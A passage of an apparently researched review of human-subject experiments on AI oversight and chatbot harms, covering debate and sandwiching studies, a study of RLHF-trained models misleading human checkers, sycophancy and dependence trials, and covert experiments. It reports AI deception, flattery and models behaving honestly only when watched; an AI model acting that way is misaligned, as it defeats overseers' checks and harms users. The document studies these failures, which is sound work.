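Tools improved and users gained experience between METR's two trials, so comparing the trials can't show how much each change affected the results. Researchers could separate the two effects by including an old model in each new trial. Suppose 30% of volunteers complete a task with a certain model this year. Next year, 38% of new volunteers complete it with the same model, and 50% with the latest one. If the two sets of volunteers are otherwise comparable, 8 points of the increase come from changes in users and 12 from the better model. Testing only the latest model next year would show just the 20-point total. This method would require AI companies to keep old models available to researchers.

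Several rounds of trials should show how long findings last. If each new model reversed the previous result, or led to a different decision about safeguards, the sceptics would be right that most trials of AI products come too late to be useful. If the direction of an effect stayed the same and benchmarks predicted its size, two trials a year might be enough. Researchers could also state in advance what would make them distrust a result, such as the release of a model that prompts users for missing information, and repeat the trial when that happens rather than on a fixed date.

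## What experiments with human judges say about supervising stronger AI

Trials that keep an old model for comparison show how much results have changed between existing models. Researchers who study oversight have to prepare for future systems that know more and reason better than the people supervising them. Irving and Askell thought that experiments on human judges would help. Sceptics doubt that people working with today's AI can show how anyone would cope with a far more capable one, and they have a stronger case here than on most other points.

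### Sandwiching

To find out whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, researchers need someone who can tell whether the supervision worked. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts use a model to do a task, and experts check the result. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a full design. If the task is to give medical advice, the non-experts can question the model, compare its answers or train it further, but they can't ask a doctor or read the medical literature. If doctors then judge the advice poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They are looking for a method that non-experts can get right at the first attempt, because no expert will be able to check a system that surpasses all of them.

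Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which ten people answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an AI assistant. Half answered exam questions from many subjects, and half answered questions about a short story they had only five minutes to read. On the exam questions, people alone were right 57.2% of the time, the model at its best 65.6%, and people with the model 75.4%. On the stories, the figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Published estimates for experts are 90% on the exam questions and 93.5% on the stories.

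This was encouraging, but it wasn't a full test of the design. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible when supervising a superhuman system. Two of the ten participants had done better alone than the model, and the researchers left them out. The design requires non-experts who know less than the model, but leaving out the most able people makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless.

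In a full sandwiching experiment, the non-experts decide when the work is good enough, so their confidence matters as much as their accuracy. Even when the participants' combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Much of the later research with human judges has tested debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave debaters an advantage in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. Two people who had read a science fiction story argued for rival answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. In other sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the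 wrong answer half the time. These sessions imitate a bad outcome of training from human feedback, in which an AI has learned to sound right and nobody contradicts it.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser (p = 0.04). They did this even though an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so more skilful debaters might help judges more. But the 413 sessions involved only 19 people, six of them members of the research team, and the single-adviser sessions began months after the debates.

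Accuracy also hides how overconfident the judges were. They stated a probability *p* for the answer that turned out to be correct, and their score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Judges with a single human adviser averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by not listening. They were right 74% of the time, and if they had always claimed to be 74% sure, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. But they were sometimes very sure of a wrong answer, and being 95% sure of a wrong answer scores −4.3. In debates between people, judges averaged −0.89.

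When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% of the time with a single adviser. GPT-4 was worse at deceiving judges than people were. When it gave wrong advice, it deceived them in 13% of sessions, compared with 40% for dishonest human advisers.

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a better result with the newer GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and software chose the most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% unaided. As supporters of debate had hoped, making both debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, while making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. However, Khan and colleagues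 warn that their method relies on quotations the judge can trust, since a lying debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

### Debates without a hidden text

Judges in these experiments had no opinion about the story beforehand. People who supervise AI will often have opinions, and two later studies measured judges' views before and after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges assessed claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about science and technology that few people know much about. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges knew less than they did, though no information was hidden from them.

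| Experiment | Subject | After a debate | After a single adviser | Before or without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 | 70.1% | 60.0% | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (adviser) |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 57.6% | 48.8% | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (adviser) |

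Judges' accuracy varied widely between studies, but debate beat the single adviser by nine or ten points in every comparison except Michael and colleagues' sessions with GPT-4. Irving and Askell had hoped that comparisons between methods would hold up better than absolute results, and these figures are some evidence that they do. The single adviser is a weak baseline, though, because a real AI assistant would probably be right more than half the time.

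The result reported by Carro and colleagues is also weaker than it looks. Judges in the debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, while those in the adviser group started slightly above 50%. A debate that only confused the judges until they guessed would have raised their accuracy to 50%. The percentages imply only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so chance could easily explain both the 57.6% accuracy after the debate and the difference from the adviser group. A trial would need about 500 judges per group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

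In the same study, debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why it works so well when the story is hidden from the judge.

### Training an AI on people's approval

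A future AI may also have learned from experience what its supervisors fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this by having people check a model's work before and after it was trained on human feedback. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long story. In another, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own test cases.

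Training barely improved the models' answers, but people accepted more of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two versions of the story task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. After training, the faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the training code. It had cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The second model, which scored the answers in place of a human rater, never saw the story, so training could reward the first model only for sounding right. When the researchers used a newer model and gave both models the full story in one version of the task, training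 raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part of the study with people.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the story from the scoring model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long document. Such supervisors exist, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. The study still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained this way, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. The fault was in the software rather than in the treatment of participants, so even an expert in human experiments could have missed it.

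### How many of an AI's errors people can catch

People can usefully supervise an AI that is better than they are if they catch some of its errors and researchers can tell when to believe them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people could contribute in this way, using 3,957 items from eight sets of tasks. In some, people had to decide whether an AI had lied, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, or whether an agent had secretly sabotaged its work. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning and fairness. Three people rated each item without help, three with one form of AI help and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements by 416 raters. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

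Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items on which the human answer is right and the model's answer is wrong. For people without help and Anthropic's Sonnet model, the four possible outcomes were:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The model was right 65.3% of the time and people 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would reach

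65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

People and the model often failed on the same items. If their errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or about 22%. People still contributed more than a second AI would have. On the items set aside for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for people paired with either model. A company that replaces its human reviewers with another model may therefore lose some corrections that only people would have made.

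### When help makes people repeat the AI's errors

The first form of help showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet had got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Since Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all items, the opportunity fell from

0.347 × 36.7% = 12.7% to 0.347 × 20.6% = 7.1%

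and the ceiling from 78.0% to about 72%. On the items that Sonnet had got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which almost hid the loss. A company that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the help was harmless, although it had removed over two-fifths of the corrections that made people worth asking.

In the second form of help, Gemini divided each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Some tasks left raters with little to do. For example, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts on questions about cultural knowledge. When raters checked detailed plans that were unsafe, they recognised the danger in 89.7% of cases without help, 81.2% with the first form and 84.9% with the second.

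The remaining corrections are useful only if someone can identify them. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the human's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points lower than the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

These figures don't show how often human reviewers would catch an AI's errors in real work. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model had scored below 70% and excluded several on which models were nearly perfect, so the raters had more errors to correct than they would with a more accurate AI. The raters were also online workers with no particular expertise, and specialists might catch more.

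The comparison between people with and without help also needs caution, because different people took part in each condition and the researchers can't confirm that they assigned people at random. However, if the raters with help had been less able, they should have done worse even on the items that the model got right. They did better on those, which suggests that they were following the AI. The AI helping them also couldn't search the web, while the version that answered alone could on two sets of factual questions. On one of these sets, human accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the first form of help, and bad suggestions may explain much of that fall.

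An earlier study by researchers at Google DeepMind suggests that the kind of help matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least sure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy by

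(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

to 89.3%. When the raters also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, it reached 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise reports, from two studies, that it is hard to help judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually right.

The benefit that Jain and colleagues found didn't last. As raters gained practice, seeing the evidence stopped helping them, and seeing the AI's verdict made them worse. Jain and colleagues' method also has a safety gap, because people see only the cases the AI is unsure about. Nobody checks the AI's answer when it is confidently wrong or deceptively pretends to be confident.

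### From a gap in knowledge to a gap in ability

Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in knowledge, which one good quotation can close. When the judge reads that the captain was already dead, for example, she understands why the other debater is wrong. A gap in ability may be harder to close. A chess beginner who sees a grandmaster's best move still doesn't know why it is the best, and the explanation may involve positions that he can't evaluate either. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments tested only the gap in knowledge, as do Khan and colleagues.

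Carro and colleagues came closer to studying a gap in ability by pairing ordinary people with a model that does well on many benchmarks. But their questions were hard mainly because the subjects were unfamiliar, and judges didn't have to follow long chains of reasoning. So it is unclear whether their judges did worse than those in the story experiments because the gap was of a different kind or because the judges already had mistaken beliefs.

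Some evidence suggests that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI widens. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Engels and colleagues tested several oversight methods in four games in 2025, and all the methods succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Extrapolating from a trend like that is risky, because the same early results can come before a steady decline or a sudden drop. Suppose judges are right 90%, 85% and 80% of the time with three successive models. Extending the trend in a straight line gives 75% with the fourth. But if the fourth model's arguments are the first that judges can't follow at all, they will be guessing, and right 50% of the time.

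Irving and Askell trusted failures in such experiments more than successes because they expected the task to get harder. But some failures go away as AI improves. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 took part in 2023 because the debaters lacked skill, which was bound to improve. In 2024, with a newer model and better arguments, it did have an advantage. The failures to take most seriously are those whose causes will remain or get worse as AI improves. One such cause is people's tendency to follow an AI that is usually right, because a better AI will be right more often and give them more reason to stop checking.

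### What would settle the dispute

A small trial that randomly assigned raters to different kinds of help could settle one part of the dispute, which is whether the help causes them to miss errors. Detecting a fall from 36.7% to 20.6% takes about 120 items per group that the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on about a third of items, that means about 350 items per group, less than a tenth of the number Shi and colleagues used. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the items the model gets wrong, since the average can hide the effect.

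To learn about supervising stronger systems, researchers need to vary the gap in ability between the judges and the AI. AI already outperforms many people at work that a computer can check, such as writing a program to an exact specification, so researchers no longer have to create a gap by hiding a text from the judges. They could plant errors in such work and ask first-year students, graduates and professionals to find them, with several generations of models as assistants or debaters. A computer would check the answers, as experts do in a sandwiching experiment, so the design would still work where AI surpasses every human expert.

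One of the models should have been rewarded in training for getting flawed work past people. Carro and colleagues point out that their own experiment measured judges' average performance, not their performance against an opponent who looks for their weaknesses. Before each new model arrives, researchers would publish a forecast of how well each group of judges will do with it. If the forecasts kept coming true, experiments with people today would be a reasonable guide to at least the next generation of AI. If judges' accuracy repeatedly fell far below the forecasts, the sceptics would be right, and a successful experiment would be no reason to trust an oversight method with the next model.

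Experiments with human judges can't rule out that an AI argues honestly only because it recognises the test. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained in a way that tends to make models honest, and that debate may not work with deceptive models.

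## Measuring harm from long use, and the limits ethics sets

An experiment on human judges can be over in an afternoon, but some of the harms that worry safety researchers take months or years to develop. A person may slowly come to depend on a chatbot, or lose a skill they no longer practice, and the worst outcomes may affect only a few people in a million. As Ibrahim and colleagues argue, testing a model by itself won't reveal such harms. Experiments on people may miss them too, because most trials are short and fairly small, and researchers must not knowingly cause anyone serious harm.

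### A month with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked Americans to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness on a 1-to-4 scale and emotional dependence on the chatbot on a 1-to-5 scale.

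The differences between the groups were small. After adjusting for how long people talked, participants with the engaging voice ended the month 0.03 points less lonely than those with text, and 0.11 points less dependent. The loneliness difference was about 0.04 standard deviations, based on the standard deviation of 0.77 at the start. These differences are also uncertain, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. A text user who talks for ten minutes a day is therefore more unusual than a voice user who does the same, and comparing the two partly undoes the random assignment.

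Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to spend more time. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compares such a group with people who chat with Replika, a popular companion app.

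Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the ChatGPT trial completed it. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded others, such as those who skipped the daily task three days in a row. If the chatbot made some people miserable and they stopped using it, the results would leave out the people who matter most for measuring harm.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, lost far fewer participants. Of the 1,996 British adults who started their month-long trial, 91% finished. The researchers also controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely, by adding or subtracting measured amounts of a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user. This gave them five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and confiding. Participants couldn't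 easily change their version by asking it to behave differently. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, half of them about their feelings and personal lives and half about British politics.

At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the advantage had fallen to four points. But people with a warm version were, on average, about six points sadder when the week's conversations ended and about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect over the month.

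Records of ordinary use could not have shown this. Lonely people may prefer warm chatbots, in which case users of warm chatbots would be more attached even if the warmth had no effect. Random assignment rules out that explanation, but it doesn't show which feature of the warm versions caused the attachment. In separate tests, the adjustment that made the model warmer also made it much more likely to flatter the user.

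Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway in warmth between the unadjusted model and that version, so a company that made its chatbot slightly warmer might increase attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. About 23% of participants showed this pattern, which is a trend in a person's ratings over four weeks and not a diagnosis. It was about four percentage points more common among people given a warm version of the chatbot than among those given a cold one. Another 1,506 people had only one session, and a month later the chatbot's warmth had made no clear difference to their interest in AI companionship. This suggests that the effect requires repeated use, but the researchers did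 not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions.

### Effects of a single session

Some experiments study a slow harm by measuring what may be its first step. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Then they had 800 people recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. Half got a model that took their side, and half got one that disapproved of what they had done.

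On a scale from 1 to 7, people who used the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two other experiments with 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Participants trusted the flattering replies more and were 13% more willing to return for advice, so a company that judged its chatbot by satisfaction and repeat visits would have preferred the flattering version. In one of the experiments, people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

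The design had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people contrite rather than from flattery making them stubborn. No one had established that the participants in the live chats were in the wrong, and a person who apologises for something that wasn't their fault isn't obviously better off. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one exchange, so they can't show whether people went on to apologise, or whether the effect of flattery would build up over months or fade, as some of the warm chatbot's appeal did.

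In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the first step in another slow harm, the failure to learn. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, 52 mostly junior software engineers had 35 minutes to write programs with an unfamiliar set of Python tools. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%. The AI users had finished programming about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

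With so few participants, the true gap in quiz scores could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The measured gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to supervise an AI that writes it. From recordings of the sessions, the researchers also identified six ways of using the assistant. People who handed over the whole task averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. But the groups had only two to seven members, and participants chose their own approach, so more skilled engineers may have asked better questions. A later trial could assign the approach at random.

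An experiment was necessary because records of AI use show finished work but not what the user learned from it. Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude had suggested that AI could make some tasks 80% faster. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to tests of what they can do alone, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. Such a project could also follow people for longer, since Anthropic says it is still unclear whether a quiz taken minutes after a task predicts skill in the long run. An engineer might make up the gap in a week of practice or fall further behind with every new tool.

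### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose that none of the *n* people in a trial suffers a certain harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For a trial of about 1,000 people, that is 0.3%. Among a billion users, it would be three million people.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, every conversation had a button for reporting harm, and participants used it only for technical problems. With about 2,000 participants, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 0.15%, or 1.5 million people in a billion. The true rate could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the participants resemble ordinary users, that the harm would appear within the month, and that anyone harmed would press the button. Participants in the ChatGPT trial spent an average of two and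 a half hours with the chatbot over the month, and a heavy user can spend that long in one evening.

| True rate of harm | Participants needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case | People harmed among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |

A single case can't show that a chatbot caused a breakdown, because people also have breakdowns without using one. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a certain kind of crisis in a given month, and a chatbot doubles the risk. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 235,000 people per group to detect the increase.

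Researchers would need far fewer participants if they knew who was at risk. If a harm affects 5% of a vulnerable group and nobody else, and that group makes up 2% of users, the overall rate is one in 1,000. A trial of the general public would then need 3,000 people for a good chance of seeing a single case, while a trial that recruited only vulnerable people would need 60. But an ethics committee would be most reluctant to let researchers expose these people to the risk.

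### Looking for harm that has already happened

Researchers can instead look for harm in what people are already doing. The main example using usage logs is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the ChatGPT trial. The researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence. They also looked more closely at about 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most showed such signs rarely or never, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. A trial of 1,000 ordinary people would include few if any such users.

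Researchers couldn't tell from the logs why these users behaved as they did. When emotional language became more frequent over time, the cause might have been ChatGPT or something in the user's life. Researchers can also infer the wrong cause from logs. In a sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers randomly assigned people in the trial to voice or text, voice users didn't clearly show more of these signs. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

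Rare events are also hard to measure. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a crisis, and that software detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will flag 90 real crises and about 10,000 false ones. Someone could read the flagged conversations to sort them, but Phang and colleagues had ruled out human review to protect users' privacy. Logs also don't show what happens after a user closes the app, including whether someone who stopped writing had recovered or come to harm.

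Incident reports, such as complaints, news stories and lawsuits, can draw attention to a harm nobody thought to look for. Doctors first linked thalidomide to birth defects by reporting unusual cases. But reports don't show how many people used the product without harm, and they depend on who complains and which stories attract journalists. With so many users, many harms will also follow chatbot use by coincidence. About nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that rate would mean about 90,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have talked to one recently.

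In a case study, researchers with access to the messages, medical records and family of someone who came to harm can establish the order of events. They might find that a delusion existed before the first conversation, or that the chatbot introduced it and then argued against seeing a doctor. Such a finding could give a developer something to fix straight away. But a case study can't show how common the problem is, or what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

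Once there are enough cases, researchers can compare them with similar people who came to no harm. This is how doctors built much of the early evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose that 30% of patients admitted to hospital with a first psychotic episode had been heavy chatbot users, compared with 15% of similar people without one. The odds of heavy use would be

(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 2.4

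times as high among the patients. A few hundred people in each group would be enough to detect this, however rare the illness is in the population. The main alternative explanation is that people who are becoming ill talk to chatbots more. Researchers could partly check this by counting only the use that came before the first symptoms.

### How protecting participants limits the evidence

Research ethics rules out the most direct experiment, exposing people to a suspected cause of severe harm and counting how many are harmed. Researchers have to study milder effects and stop if someone is in danger. To keep the risk low, Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels and apologies in their experiments, although their tests of the models covered much more harmful behaviour. Fang and colleagues monitored how long participants used ChatGPT so that they could respond to extreme use, and gave participants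 details of mental health support. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week.

These precautions are right, but they also change what the trials measure. Someone who can end a conversation and alert the researchers by pressing a button may come to less harm than someone who uses the same chatbot alone. Asking for consent also affects the results, because people who know that researchers are studying their emotions may behave differently, and the most troubled may not volunteer. If a trial finds no severe harm, that result is partly due to its safeguards.

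Not all AI research has such safeguards. McKee's figures on ethics review differ widely between the two conferences he examined. Among papers that collected data from people, 53.6% at NeurIPS reported an independent review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. For informed consent, the figures were 43.8% and 2.6%.

Companies have more freedom than universities. The Common Rule mainly covers research that the American government conducts or funds, so a company that experiments on its own users with its own money usually needs no outside approval. McKee also points out that companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if an agreement lets people report harm, its legal language may frighten them out of doing so, which also deprives researchers of evidence.

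### Experiments without consent

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for a week. Some saw fewer cheerful posts from friends and others fewer gloomy ones. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The users didn't know about the experiment. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's general terms as consent, and Cornell's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

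The experiment had a huge sample of people behaving normally, which trials with volunteers lack, and this let the researchers detect a tiny effect. But they had only the words people posted, and someone can write fewer cheerful words because their friends are writing fewer, without feeling any worse. Because the participants didn't know they were in a study, the researchers couldn't ask them how they felt.

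In a covert experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so that the AI could adapt its argument. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project, but its recommendations weren't binding. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish.

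A draft had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. If that is right, it is important evidence from real arguments about the risk of manipulation. But the researchers relied on users publicly acknowledging a change of mind. They couldn't check whether the new opinions lasted, or even be sure that all the users were human. They also put future research at risk, since people who suspect that a stranger's story of abuse is part of an experiment have good reason to leave the forum.

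Companies can change how a chatbot treats people without running an experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. If the company had given the update to a random half of its users and compared the two halves, many people would have called that an unethical experiment. Giving it to everyone exposed more people to the risk and taught researchers less. This is a reason to test changes on consenting users before release, though it doesn't justify secret trials.

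Researchers may also randomly assign people to a possible protection, provided nobody yet knows whether it works. They could offer heavy users a colder chatbot or a daily time limit, and compare them with heavy users who continue as before. If the protected group did better, that would be evidence that their earlier use had been harming them. The protection might itself do harm, so these trials need monitoring too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

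Phang and colleagues think users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to it. Even so, a trial of this kind could be large enough to study rare harms. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users when they wrote, so if one in 500 had agreed, the trial would have had more than 800,000 participants. Researchers would also need permission to link the results to medical records, because a company's own data don't show who went to hospital.

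### Whether mild effects predict severe harm

Every month-long chatbot trial described here relies on the assumption that a milder effect is a sign of a more serious one. For example, the trials use sadness at the end of a week's conversations as a sign of dependence, and answers to a loneliness questionnaire as a sign of having fewer friends. Such an assumption can fail badly, as it did with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but made patients more likely to die.

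The milder measures sometimes give conflicting results. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found more attachment but no change in emotional health. A company could make either chatbot look safe or harmful by choosing which result to report, and nobody knows which measure best predicts harm a year later.

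The simplest check is to contact the participants again. If the people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less were seeing less of their friends a year later, that combination would be a useful warning sign. It might still not be a cause, since an underlying depression could produce both. Researchers would learn more by testing several protections and measuring both the mild effect, sadness, and the serious one, losing touch with friends. If the protections that reduced sadness most also best kept people in touch with their friends, developers could use sadness as a quick test of the next protection. But a protection could also reduce sadness by making the chatbot so dull that users switched to a competitor's. The quick test would then show an improvement even though the users were no better off.

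Skill is easier to check, because researchers can safely measure the more serious outcome. They could bring the engineers back after three months, ask them to find planted errors in AI-written code, and see whether scores on the first quiz predicted who found the errors.

Researchers can study the most serious harms only after they have happened. With permission from patients or their families, they could check whether the signs that the trials measured had appeared in conversations before the crisis more often than in those of similar users who stayed well. Trials of attachment would be a reasonable way to study the danger if most people in crisis had first become attached to the chatbot. But if many had developed delusions within days, without any attachment, those trials would be measuring the wrong thing, however many people they included.

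## What domain experts and affected people can contribute

A psychiatrist who treats people in crisis may know which warning signs come first, and so may someone who has lived through a crisis. Supporters of participation think AI safety should make far more use of such knowledge. Sceptics doubt that developers can learn much from a dozen people about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. How much developers can learn depends on what the participants do. Experts can define harm and grade a model's behaviour, members of the public can say which values a model should follow, and users can find problems that developers didn't foresee.

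### Clinicians who write the rules

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how safely chatbots talk to 13- to 17-year-olds about mental health. Twelve American clinicians with experience in adolescent mental health did much of the design. They wrote 106 scenarios, and a second clinician checked whether each one sounded realistic. For an early set of 72 scenarios, they also stated what a chatbot should and shouldn't do. The researchers turned these statements into scoring rules and revised them with the clinicians over 11 rounds, ending with 22 rules. One rule covers teenagers in immediate danger of suicide. The chatbot's very next message has to point the teenager to emergency services or a crisis line, and its later messages must go on urging them to seek help for as long as the danger lasts. A chatbot that first mentions these services several messages later can't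 earn a full pass.

One AI model played teenagers, 18 chatbots replied, and another AI model scored the 32,555 conversations. No real teenagers took part. The overall failure rate was 43.3%, and it fell to 24.9% when the chatbots had a standing instruction that gave the user's age and told them to put safety first. With the instruction, failures over emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. A list of forbidden outputs would not have revealed that failure, because the chatbot's only mistake is not asking the user about the risk.

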